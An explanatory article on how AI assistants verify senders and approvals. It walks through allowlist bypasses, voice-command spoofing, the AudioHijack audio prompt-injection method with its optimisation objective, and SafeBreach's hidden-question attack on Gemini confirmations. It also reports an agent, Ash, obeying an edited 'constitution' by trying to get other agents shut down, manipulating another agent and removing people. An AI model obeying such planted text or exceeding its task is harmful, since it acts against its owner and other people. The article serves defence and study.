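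On Slack, an owner who opened direct messages to everyone also let everyone run privileged commands. On Twitch, the list of permitted users wasn't enforced unless the owner also filled in a separate list of roles. In BlueBubbles, an optional plugin for iMessage, leaving the allowFrom list blank disabled both pairing and the allowlist, according to OSV's *Access Control Bypass via Empty allowFrom Configuration* (2026), though an owner might reasonably expect a blank list to admit nobody.

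OSV's *Privilege Escalation via chat.send to Allowlist Persistence* (2026) describes how a program connected to the Gateway with ordinary write access could edit the list of who was allowed in, a change that should have required administrator rights.

| Flaw | CVSS severity | Conditions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord allowlist matched display names | 8.6, high | A Discord account, and a listed name to copy | 2026.5.7 |
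| Slack allowlist matched display names (GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86) | 8.6, high | A Slack account whose display name the attacker can change | 2026.5.3 |
| Client could rewrite allowlists (CVE-2026-35621) | 7.1, high | Existing write access to the Gateway | 2026.3.24 |
| Empty BlueBubbles allowlist disabled the checks (CVE-2026-22170) | 6.3, medium | The optional plugin, with the list left empty | 2026.2.22 |

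NVD lists the first beta of 2026.5.7 as still affected, so owners need the stable release. The Slack entry lists 2026.5.3 as the fixed version but also 2026.5.3-1 as the last affected one. These are probably consistent, because the entry uses a hyphenated suffix to mark a test version that comes before the plain number. Owners can avoid the question by installing the stable 2026.5.7 or anything later, which comes after every fix in the table.

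The scores rate a flaw in the gate regardless of what a particular agent controls. The Discord flaw scores 8.6 whether the agent looks up train times or can unlock the front door.

Another flaw affected messages that had already passed the gate. OpenClaw agents can send messages from one session to another. According to GitLab, OpenClaw stored these messages under the "user" role with no record of where they came from. The receiving model could therefore mistake another session's output for a direct instruction from a person. The software itself had applied the real user label to the wrong text, so a model that read every role correctly would have made the same mistake. In role spoofing, by contrast, an outsider imitates the label.

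### Orders by voice

A spoken command arrives with no account or user ID attached, so speaker recognition is used to check whose voice it is. The owner records sample phrases, the software turns them into a numerical profile of the voice, and later speech has to score above a set threshold for similarity to that profile. The software may reject the owner when they have a cold if the threshold is strict, or accept a brother who sounds similar if it is loose.

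A voice match shows only that the sound resembles the owner's voice. A recording or a cloned voice can also match when the owner isn't in the room, and even an owner who is there may not have been talking to the assistant. A match is good enough for choosing whose calendar to read out, but it is weak evidence for opening a door.

Some devices have obeyed voice commands that nobody in the house gave. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. They generated the commands with Google's text-to-speech software. An attacker near the Echo could pair a phone with it over Bluetooth in about 25 seconds, without a PIN, and reconnect days later to play the commands. A distant attacker could instead persuade someone to open a malicious radio station on the device.

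The Echo normally lowered its volume when it heard its wake word, which made the rest of the command harder to recognise. The researchers found a second flaw that kept the volume up over Bluetooth and doubled the recognition rate on average. Using both flaws, they got the Echo to execute commands correctly 99% of the time. They could control household devices, buy things and change linked calendars. Alexa required a spoken PIN for some sensitive actions, but a malicious app could stay open for more than an hour, answer in Alexa's place and ask the owner for the PIN. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

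These results describe the Echo of 2022, but they suggest a check that doesn't depend on recognising anyone. The device was producing the sound itself, so its software could in principle have compared the microphone's input with the loudspeaker's output and ignored any sound that matched.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

Anyone in the room could have heard those commands. Researchers have also tried to hide commands inside other sounds, an idea that goes back at least to *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). Esposito and colleagues tried some of these hidden commands on the Echo but found them too unreliable for a real attack.

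A more successful version, AudioHijack, targets newer models that process sound directly, without turning it into text first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, and CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reported that they would present it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary clip, such as 15 seconds of music. When a user asks an assistant to transcribe or identify the clip, the assistant does what the attacker chose, such as sending an email.

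The attacker finds the right alteration by adjusting the clip thousands of times to reduce a combined error:

L = L_adv + αL_pen + βL_att

L_adv measures how far the model's output is from the response the attacker wants. L_pen measures how much the clip differs from the original with some natural echo added, so that the change sounds like the acoustics of a room. L_att equals max(κ − W, 0), where W is the average share of the model's attention that goes to the clip and κ is a minimum set by the attacker. This term shifts the model's attention from the user's words to the clip. α and β set the balance between the three terms. Because an attacker can't know what the user will ask, the researchers trained each clip on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others.

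Across 13 models, average success rates ran from 79% to 96% depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three of the models could use tools. In the hardest test, they had to read the user's calendar and then email the contents, which worked 95%, 83% and 59% of the time. Voxtral-Mini had the lowest rate, and it often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

The attack also got commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral to misuse tools, with success rates of 41% to 65%. However, the researchers sent only clips that had already worked on a local model, and they supplied the tools themselves rather than attacking a finished consumer assistant.

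"Inaudible" in the headline is misleading, since the user hears the music and only the alteration is hard to notice. Chen and colleagues used acoustic measurements to judge how noticeable the alteration was and didn't test human listeners. The attacker needs the internal details of the target model or a closely related one. The researchers didn't try the attack on phones or smart speakers.

Warning the model in its prompt made little difference in most cases. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of the attacks. Inspecting its attention caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker used a gentler alteration. That alteration lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points.

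Even perfect speaker recognition wouldn't stop AudioHijack. The clip doesn't imitate the owner's voice, and the owner may have given it to the assistant.

### Stable identifiers and keys

The remedy for copied names is to tie authority to something the sender can't choose. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, which would have let Ash compare the sender's ID with the owner's in the new channel. They call this a partial fix because other platforms may not offer a reliable ID. This approach also relies on the model to make the comparison. An allowlist of IDs is stronger because ordinary code checks it every time, whatever the conversation contains.

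OpenClaw's example of a trusted group lists people by numeric ID on Discord and Telegram but by phone number on WhatsApp. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so a WhatsApp entry can eventually point to a different person, as an abandoned Telegram username can.

A sender ID can also be forged if the assistant doesn't verify where the message came from. Telegram can deliver messages by sending them to a web address on the owner's machine, an option that OpenClaw leaves off by default. GitLab reports that if the owner enabled this option without setting a secret, OpenClaw might accept forged messages from anyone who could reach that address. The attacker could fill in any sender ID, including the owner's, so even a strict allowlist would let the message through.

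Cryptographic keys reduce an assistant's reliance on chat platforms, because a device can prove directly that it holds a key. OpenClaw treats the owner's phones and computers differently from chat contacts. A new phone joins with a setup code containing a token that works once and expires after ten minutes. OpenClaw's rule for automatically approving devices on a trusted network doesn't cover a change of public key. But the recommended setting gives the phone full administrative access, so anyone who steals it unlocked gets that access too.

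An assistant that identifies every sender correctly can still receive hostile instructions, because a trusted sender can forward someone else's words. For example, a sister whom the owner has approved might forward a web page or voice note made by a stranger. Her ID would match and her key would be valid, even if the forwarded content contained a hostile instruction.

A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded to check the date, Ash followed the rules, which included trying to get other agents to shut down, and emailed another agent, Flux, to manipulate it into doing so. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link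 with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked. A check on the sender would have passed the email to Flux, because it did come from Ash.

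## Why is a spoken "yes" not enough to approve an action?

An assistant can identify its owner correctly and still be wrong about what the owner agreed to. Asking for confirmation should prevent this. In an example from Google, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the events it found and asks the user to confirm. A "yes" is good evidence of approval if the owner gave it, had seen or heard the question, and was answering about the action Gemini then carries out.

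A program that waits for the word "yes" checks none of this. The word may not come from a person. According to *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2017), an Amazon Alexa device accepted commands from a Bluetooth loudspeaker up to eight metres away, even with nobody around. Esposito and colleagues later got an Echo to carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker also may not need to fake the voice. In the attack that Or Yair of SafeBreach built against Gemini in 2025, the real owner says "yes" and means it, but is answering a different question.

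### How Fake Context Alignment worked

Google's fixes had stopped Yair's delayed instructions, such as one to open a window when the owner next said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini still opened the window when the owner asked for it outright. It also opened the window when the owner said "yes" after the planted text had made Gemini ask whether to open it.

SafeBreach inferred from these trials that a security check compared the owner's last words with Gemini's last output, and allowed a powerful tool to run if the "yes" made sense as an answer. Yair couldn't see Google's code, so this is only a likely explanation. The trials also can't show whether a separate program made the comparison or the model had learned to make it.

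A check like this is sensible, because a "yes" that answers no question shouldn't open a window. But it relies on Gemini's output to show what the owner heard. The attacker's message was already in the context when Gemini wrote that output, so the attacker could choose the question and keep the owner from understanding it.

Yair did this in two ways. In the first, Gemini finished reading the notifications, asked in Chinese whether to open the window, and then asked in English whether that was all the owner needed. An owner who doesn't know Chinese might take the foreign phrase for a glitch and answer the English question. The second way relied on Gemini skipping hyperlinks when it read text aloud. Yair put the window question in a link's clickable text, so it appeared on the screen but not in the audio. Gemini then apologised aloud for an error and asked if the owner was still there.

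He then combined the two by putting the Chinese question inside the silent link, so a listener heard only ordinary English. He named the technique Fake Context Alignment because the security check matches the owner's "yes" to the Chinese question, while the owner is answering the English one.

Voice also makes this easier because Gemini opens the microphone and waits after asking a question aloud, so planted text can prompt the owner for several replies in a row. SafeBreach demonstrated the attacks on video but reports no success rates and no trial with unsuspecting users, so it is unknown how many people would answer an assistant that had suddenly switched to Chinese.

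### What the false consent unlocked

The borrowed "yes" let Yair control connected windows, a boiler and lights, much as in the calendar attacks that Google had since blocked. It also gave him access to long-term memory and scheduled tasks, which the SafeBreach team's delayed instructions had never reached. Gemini saved a false name for the owner, "Danny", and scheduled a task to read out the owner's recent messages every day at 8 PM.

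The memory belongs to the owner's account, so the false entry would also apply on the owner's tablet or smart speaker. A wrong name does little harm, but a wrong phone number for the bank might do a lot. The scheduled task may be more serious, because a single "yes" authorises the assistant to read whatever messages have arrived each evening, possibly including new ones from the attacker. SafeBreach demonstrated the scheduling but doesn't report using it for a second attack.

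Yair also used a redirect from an approved website to start a Zoom call and stream the phone's video. SafeBreach found that almost any site gets approved after serving harmless pages for a while. Even an owner who had knowingly agreed to open the website wouldn't have agreed to the call, so a confirmation tied to the first address wouldn't have covered it.

### The fix, and the effort behind the bypass

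Yair reported his findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the findings on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* both report no evidence that anyone used the technique on a real victim. Such evidence might be hard to find, because the record of a successful attack would look much like the record of an owner agreeing to open a window.

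The classifier only screens incoming text, and neither Google nor SafeBreach describes any change to how Gemini connects an answer with a question. The same trick might work again if another message got past the classifier, though Google may have fixed how Gemini makes that connection without announcing it.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that beating their own five defences would take GPUs and several months. They assume that the attacker will work on text that fools the software, but three of the five defences end by asking the user to confirm something. Yair instead used a foreign language and a link to affect what the owner could hear. This bypass doesn't test the estimate, but it does show that an attacker may target the user rather than the software.

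### A question the model can't write

The most direct fix is to have ordinary code write the confirmation question instead of the model. When the model requests a call to the window tool, the code can hold the call and use the device and action in it to write the question, "Open the bedroom window?" Only an answer to that question would count as approval. An attacker could still make Gemini produce questions in Chinese, but a "yes" to those would not authorise any action.

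*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for approvals on a screen. The approval prompt shows the tool, file and recipient that a trusted recorder has captured, rather than the assistant's description of them. If any of these change after the user approves, the software checks again. This would help with the Zoom redirect only if the software followed the redirect before asking for approval, because the tool call contained a harmless address.

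Google already provides part of what is needed. Its *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for makers of smart-home devices, explains how a device's online service can reject a command until the user acknowledges it. The service can supply the requested setting, so the assistant asks, for example, whether to set the air conditioner's heat to 28 degrees. If the user says yes, the assistant resends the command with an acknowledgement.

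That acknowledgement is a single value, "true". It doesn't record the words the user heard, so the device maker has to trust that Google's software played the right question. For a spoken confirmation, that software should play the full question in the owner's chosen language, with no model output between the question and the answer.

The assistant could also ask for a more specific reply than "yes". If the owner has to say "open the bedroom window", an attacker must get them to speak those words, which is hard to do without revealing the action. This would take a few more seconds and cause some irritation. It would solve the problem of the hidden question, but it wouldn't verify who is speaking, because a recording could still imitate the phrase. SafeBreach reports no test of a phrase like this.

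A clear question also tells the owner only what will happen, not whether the request behind it is genuine. An owner who believes a faked message from their sister will understand "Unlock the side door?" and say yes.

### PINs and phone unlocking

Google's guide describes yes-or-no acknowledgement, such as a spoken "yes", as "not recommended" for security devices. To get certified, a device maker must require a PIN before the assistant can open a door, garage, gate or window, unlock a lock, disarm an alarm, or switch a camera on or off. This requirement doesn't apply to lights or boilers.

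It's unclear why Yair could open windows with only a "yes", because SafeBreach doesn't say what type of device was registered in Google Home. The flat in the calendar study had motorised shutters, which aren't among the types that need a PIN, and a home-made connection might never have gone through certification. Either could explain the result. If so, the protection depends on a label that the device maker chose, and the owner probably doesn't know what it is.

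A PIN adds information that an attacker's message doesn't contain. The device maker's service checks the digits itself, so persuasive text won't get past it. But a correct PIN shows only that someone who knows the number took part, not what that person thought they were approving. For example, planted text might lead Gemini to report a lost connection and ask for the security code to restore it. To prevent this, the software would have to accept a PIN only in reply to its own fixed question, and keep the digits out of the model's context so that later text couldn't be used to extract them.

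People can also overhear a spoken PIN. A passenger, a cleaner or a child in the next room may learn the number the first time the owner uses it. Unlocking the phone with a fingerprint avoids this and can be combined with a system screen that names the action. Face unlock alone is weaker evidence of approval, because an owner may unlock the phone just by glancing at it to check on the assistant, so it should be combined with a deliberate press.

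### Countdown and undo

Nassi and colleagues also propose a countdown with a cancel button before the assistant carries out some actions. They left it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort.

A countdown that runs the action unless the owner cancels it treats silence as approval. That may be tolerable for switching on a lamp, but an owner whose phone is in a coat pocket can't object to a ten-second countdown they don't see. Reading the countdown aloud would help if the owner is in the room, but an attacker may choose a time when they aren't.

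The same researchers want assistants to tell users what they have done and offer a way to reverse it, such as a button that closes the windows again. How much this helps depends on the action. Turning the boiler back off limits the loss to wasted fuel. But closing a window doesn't remove a burglar who has already climbed in, and ending a video call doesn't take back the images already sent. An owner can delete a false memory only after learning that it exists.

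*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable and ask for additional confirmation when it isn't. A home assistant that did this would switch lights without asking and save its questions for things like locks, cameras and outgoing data. Asking less often matters because people stop reading prompts that appear too frequently.

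### Approval by habit

When an assistant constantly asks for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The best data on it come from coding assistants, which may ask before running each command on a programmer's computer.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early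 in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to want human review to look bad, because it published these results while promoting an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an owner at home. Still, independent studies found similar problems. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

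The prompts themselves are part of the problem. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose workings they can't see. The researchers found no way to approve an action in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, so a user who makes the same booking every week has to confirm it each time.

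Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better prompt helps. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt. Some unsafe requests looked fine in isolation, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from data the user wanted withheld.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
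|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the effect may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the results are also compatible with no difference. The last prompt also depends on software to work out the effect correctly, and in a separate test that software detected 89.2% of violations. Even with the best prompt, volunteers who knew their job was to judge requests approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones.

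Interrupting people with a warning helps, but many still miss the attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an assistant that an attacker had compromised. Of those who saw a static notice, 2.7% correctly identified the attack, compared with 17.2% of those who received an interactive alert. The alerts worked best where checking was easy. The share of people who sensed a risk rose from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, where checking took more work. People who missed the attack often trusted the assistant more after seeing the warnings, apparently because they took them as a sign that the product was carefully designed.

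Household confirmations may work better than those in coding tools. An owner knows at once whether they want the bedroom window open, while a programmer may need a minute to work out what a command does. A home assistant also has less reason to ask dozens of times an hour. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people think about a question when it is rare and substantial, although they may be rejecting plans because they are bad rather than dangerous. None of these studies measured spoken confirmations at home, where people also say "yes" just to end a conversation politely.

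### Owners who depend on voice

Requiring a tap on a screen would have stopped the silent-link attack on a driver, but only by preventing the driver from approving anything. That matters little for many actions, because Gemini can read messages aloud without confirmation and most smart-home commands can wait until the car is parked. The garage door is an exception, since the driver wants it open on arrival.

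After the assistant speaks its fixed question, the owner could instead press a button on a second device, such as a watch, steering wheel or key fob. Neither the model nor a television can press that button. Google's guide describes a weaker version, in which a door needs no further check if the owner's key fob is nearby. This is convenient, but it shows only that the fob is there, so an attacker's instruction that runs just as the owner gets home would succeed. A button press is much better evidence that the owner approved the action.

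Disabled owners may have more to lose when an assistant requires more than a spoken "yes". Someone with little use of their hands may rely on voice to unlock the door for a carer each morning, and couldn't do so if the assistant required a fingerprint. A fixed phrase and a spoken PIN would let them keep using voice, but visitors would eventually learn the PIN. Spoken digits also work poorly for someone whose speech the software often mishears. An owner who already uses an adapted switch, worked by the head or foot, could confirm with that instead.

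Many blind owners use their phones through a screen reader, software that speaks what is on the display, so an on-screen confirmation needn't exclude them if the vendor builds it properly. A screen reader might also have read out the link text that Gemini's voice output omitted.

These owners need a choice of confirmation methods for each device, because offering only the strictest one may leave them less safe. People who can't use a method will turn it off if they can, and many others do so because it annoys them. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the software not to ask again before running shell commands.

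## Which permission rules stop one channel from using another's powers?

Owners stop paying attention to confirmation questions when they hear too many, so an assistant should refuse some actions without asking. Deciding which ones is hard. Suppose an assistant reads the owner's messages aloud and also controls the front-door lock. A text arrives from the number saved for the owner's sister, saying "I'm outside, unlock the door." The assistant is able to unlock the door, but it can't tell whether she sent the text or someone forged her number.

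### What an ordinary permission leaves out

The owner granted all the necessary permissions during setup. The phone lets the assistant read notifications, and the lock maker's service has given it an access token, a digital pass that it sends with each command. When the model calls the unlock tool, the service checks that the token is valid, which confirms that the assistant is allowed to unlock the door. The service then opens the door without checking whose words prompted the command.

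The same gap can cause trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. To continue its work, the agent tries to renew the subscription. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI advises companies to limit an agent's authority to its assigned task, and to prevent untrusted content alone from authorising a consequential action.

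This applies least privilege, the principle that a component should hold only the rights its job needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work. It is easier to apply to a program with one fixed job. An assistant's job changes with every request, so someone or something has to work out which rights each request needs.

### Fewer tools per task

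One approach is to give the model only the tools that the current request needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and argues for withholding high-risk tools until the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. If the owner says "read my messages", the software supplies the tool for reading messages but not the one for unlocking the door, so the model can't unlock it even if a message persuades it to try.

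This also prevents the assistant from carrying out an open-ended request like "read my messages and deal with anything urgent", unless the software gives it nearly every tool. It doesn't help when a legitimate task needs the dangerous tool. If the owner says "read my messages, then lock up for the night", the assistant needs the tool that controls the lock. Many such tools can lock or unlock, depending on a setting, so the sister's text could lead the assistant to choose the wrong setting.

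*Capability Minimization* offers a partial answer by building on a method that shows the assistant only the tools for its next step. The assistant wouldn't see the lock tool while reading the messages. But the messages would still be in its context when the tool appeared, so they could still influence how it used the lock.

Sharma and colleagues used AgentDojo, a prompt injection test environment, to work out exactly which tools each task needed. They then allowed only those tools, but with any settings. This rule would still have permitted 99 of the 609 attacks they checked.

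### No second agent after outside text

A chaining limit bars the orchestrator from starting another agent once one has returned text from outside, no matter who wrote it. For example, the messages agent can read out a text from the user's sister, but the orchestrator can't then call the home agent. This rule doesn't require anyone to predict what the request needs.

Dividing powers among agents achieves little without a limit like this. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which several agents share messages. They installed a search agent that had a hidden malicious instruction but no access to the smart lock. When the user searched for something, the search agent asked the other agents to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent did so. The attack also worked when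 the search agent had no hidden instruction and the malicious instruction came from content it had retrieved.

This limit prevents the assistant from combining its abilities, which is much of the reason for having one. It couldn't add a dinner from the sister's text to the calendar or turn on the heating for the arrival time in an email. The limit also doesn't stop attacks that stay inside one agent, such as the calendar title that deleted other events. If the limit ends when the owner next speaks, an attacker can delay the action until the owner says "thanks". If it never ends, one message at breakfast keeps the assistant from controlling the rest of the house all day.

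Nassi and colleagues propose limits on chains of tool calls only as one of their five defences.

### No sensitive action with untrusted text in the context

The software can instead restrict tools according to the harm they can do. While untrusted text is in the context, the assistant may read, summarise and answer questions, but it may not unlock doors, spend money or send data out. This rule covers dangerous actions within a single agent as well as across agents.

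In the door example, the assistant reads out the sister's text and then refuses to unlock the door, even if the owner replies, "Yes, let her in." The software treats the unlock command as possibly influenced by someone else's words, and it can't separate that influence from the owner's reply. The owner has to open the door by hand or start a new conversation that doesn't contain the text.

This is annoying because hearing a message and acting on it is one of the most natural ways to use an assistant. When a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, OpenAI advises pausing it and requesting approval. It warns against silently widening the agent's access and against controls so awkward that people work around them.

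Some attacks remain possible. Someone has to decide which actions are sensitive, and they may treat "open a web link" as harmless even though a link can start a video call. The owner may also believe a forged text and give the order themselves in a new conversation, where rules about untrusted text don't apply.

It's also hard to decide when the restriction should end. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an assistant keeps both its conversation and its record of untrusted sources indefinitely, so a web search in the morning would make a later, unrelated request for a photo look like an attack. But if the software clears the record and keeps the conversation, a planted instruction can take effect once the record is gone. Ji and colleagues therefore clear both after each request. A separate model then retrieves any earlier messages or results that the next request needs, and the software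 restores the record of where each one came from.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a choice about which power to give up. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

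An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. A new session begins with an empty context.

The door assistant has all three properties, since it reads texts from anyone, has access to the lock and can operate it. Removing B would mean disconnecting the lock. Removing C would mean requiring the owner's approval before the assistant unlocks the door, and that confirmation would still have to be designed well.

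Removing A is the least reliable choice here. In Meta's example of an email assistant, it means processing messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The text about the door appears to come from such a person. If the assistant trusts saved contacts, it will process the forged text, and nothing else in the rule stops it from opening the door.

An assistant with only two of the properties can also do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' texts and controls the boiler, but has no access to private data, has A and C. It satisfies the rule unless the developer counts the boiler as a sensitive system. Long-term memory outlasts a session, so developers would also need to treat saved text as untrusted input.

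Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in the assistant's answers, such as a message attributed to the wrong person, and that an owner may approve a bad action without thinking. The rule also doesn't suit some useful tasks, particularly background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. "Let the courier in when he texts" is a household example. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and hopes that oversight agents may eventually do some of the approving.

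### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy determines which actions the software permits, and the programs it governs can't change that policy. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework with policies modelled on SELinux, a security system for Linux. SEAgent runs outside the model and checks each tool call against the sources of information that preceded it.

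SEAgent depends on labels that people attach to tools in advance. A developer might label the two tools in the door example like this:

| Label | Possible values | Message reader | Door lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Moderate | High |
| Privacy of the output | General, personal | Personal | General |
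| Integrity of the output | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |

Databases have labels for privacy and integrity, and agents have one for integrity.

As the assistant works, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has travelled. In this case, information goes from the owner to the assistant, from the message reader to the assistant, and then towards the lock. Before the lock runs, SEAgent checks the graph for a path that matches one of its policies. One policy denies any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes. The sister's text creates such a path, so SEAgent blocks the lock from running and the door stays shut.

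A policy can allow an action, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and follows the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the action, so a missing policy or a wrong label can let a harmful action through.

Under Ji and colleagues' criteria, for example, a tool is local if it operates on resources such as files on the device and external if it uses outside services. A developer could reasonably label a tool that reads the phone's own notification list as local. The policy above would then not match that tool, even though strangers wrote the notifications.

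The researchers had a language model label 80 tools and compared its labels with people's. Agreement was high overall, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it as moderate. With the model's label, the policy wouldn't stop an untrusted message from getting the assistant to open a link.

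### How well SEAgent worked

Ji and colleagues identify five routes of attack: a malicious user's request, tool results, poisoned databases that the assistant searches, messages between agents, and unverified agents acting directly. SEAgent keeps different users' data apart to block the first route and uses four policies against the others.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in two collections of test attacks, AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. Without a defence, 39.14% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and on the extended InjecAgent, attacks meant to cause physical harm succeeded 21.76% of the time through tool results and 80% through poisoned databases. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a fixed rule, so an attacker would have to find a path that the labels and policies miss. The researchers had no large benchmark for malicious agents or messages between agents, and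 showed only a worked case in which SEAgent stopped the smart-lock attack.

The evidence on usefulness is weaker because it comes from benchmarks other than AgentDojo. AgentDojo includes legitimate tasks that require acting on what the assistant has just read, such as changing a rent payment after a notice from the landlord. A policy strict enough to stop every attack in AgentDojo might also stop some of these tasks. The researchers tested ordinary work on two other benchmarks, but they switched off policy enforcement on one of them, so that test measured only how the rest of the system affected performance.

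On the other benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent performed about as well overall as an undefended agent when the researchers combined each task into a single request, and it blocked only two legitimate tasks. When they kept the original conversations and used SEAgent's memory system, its accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Ji and colleagues focus on the average across all tasks, which fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and call the difference modest.

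In both blocked tasks, the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or registering an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would fix the false alarms, but anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so it would also give attackers a way in.

SEAgent would also refuse some requests an owner might want. Ji and colleagues describe an owner who says, "Grant access to my daughter, her ID is available in the recent message." They used this request to attack CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the assistant reads any outside data. The attacker replaced the daughter's ID with another, and the planned call gave the wrong person access. With the labels in the table, SEAgent would stop that attack, but it would also refuse the request when the message was genuine.

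The owner could instead choose a policy that requires their approval. SEAgent's prompt lets them block the action, allow it once or always allow the pattern. Always allowing it is risky for the door because the labels describe the message reader, not the people who write the messages, so a permanent exception made for the sister might also cover texts from strangers. A developer could write a narrower rule that applied only when the assistant searched for messages from her number, but a forged text might still match.

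The researchers present their four policies as a starting point that users can extend. They accept that labels fixed in advance are less adaptable, but argue that these labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit.

### Policies written for each task

Unlike fixed labels, a task policy can express what the owner wants today, because the software creates it after receiving the request. But few owners would write formal rules before asking an assistant to read their messages, so most systems use a language model to write the rules.

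*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that produces a policy for each purpose and keeps outside text away from the model that writes it. The model sees the owner's request, the tool descriptions and context that the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It writes rules about which tools may run and with what settings, and gives a reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against the rules.

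If the owner asks the assistant to read messages, Conseca can write a policy that excludes the lock, and it can do this before any model receives the sister's text. "Do what my sister asks in her text" is harder to handle. The policy writer can't read the text, so it doesn't know whether she wants the door opened or the heating turned on, and its policy has to allow too much or too little. Tsai and Bagdasarian raise the same problem with a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. They suggest asking the user for more information or cleaning tool results so that the policy writer can safely read them.

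In a small trial, an assistant with Conseca completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks. It completed 14 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Checking one action at a time can also fail because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, an assistant misled by an attacker could propose a series of actions that each look harmless. Suppose a policy lets the assistant save new contacts and send the door code to any contact. Each permission may seem reasonable, but together they let the assistant add a stranger as a contact and then send them the code.

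*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a policy based on the owner's request, but updates it as the assistant learns more. This allows useful work that would be hard to anticipate with Conseca. The updates also expose the policy-writing model to untrusted text, so Progent limits what that model can change without approval.

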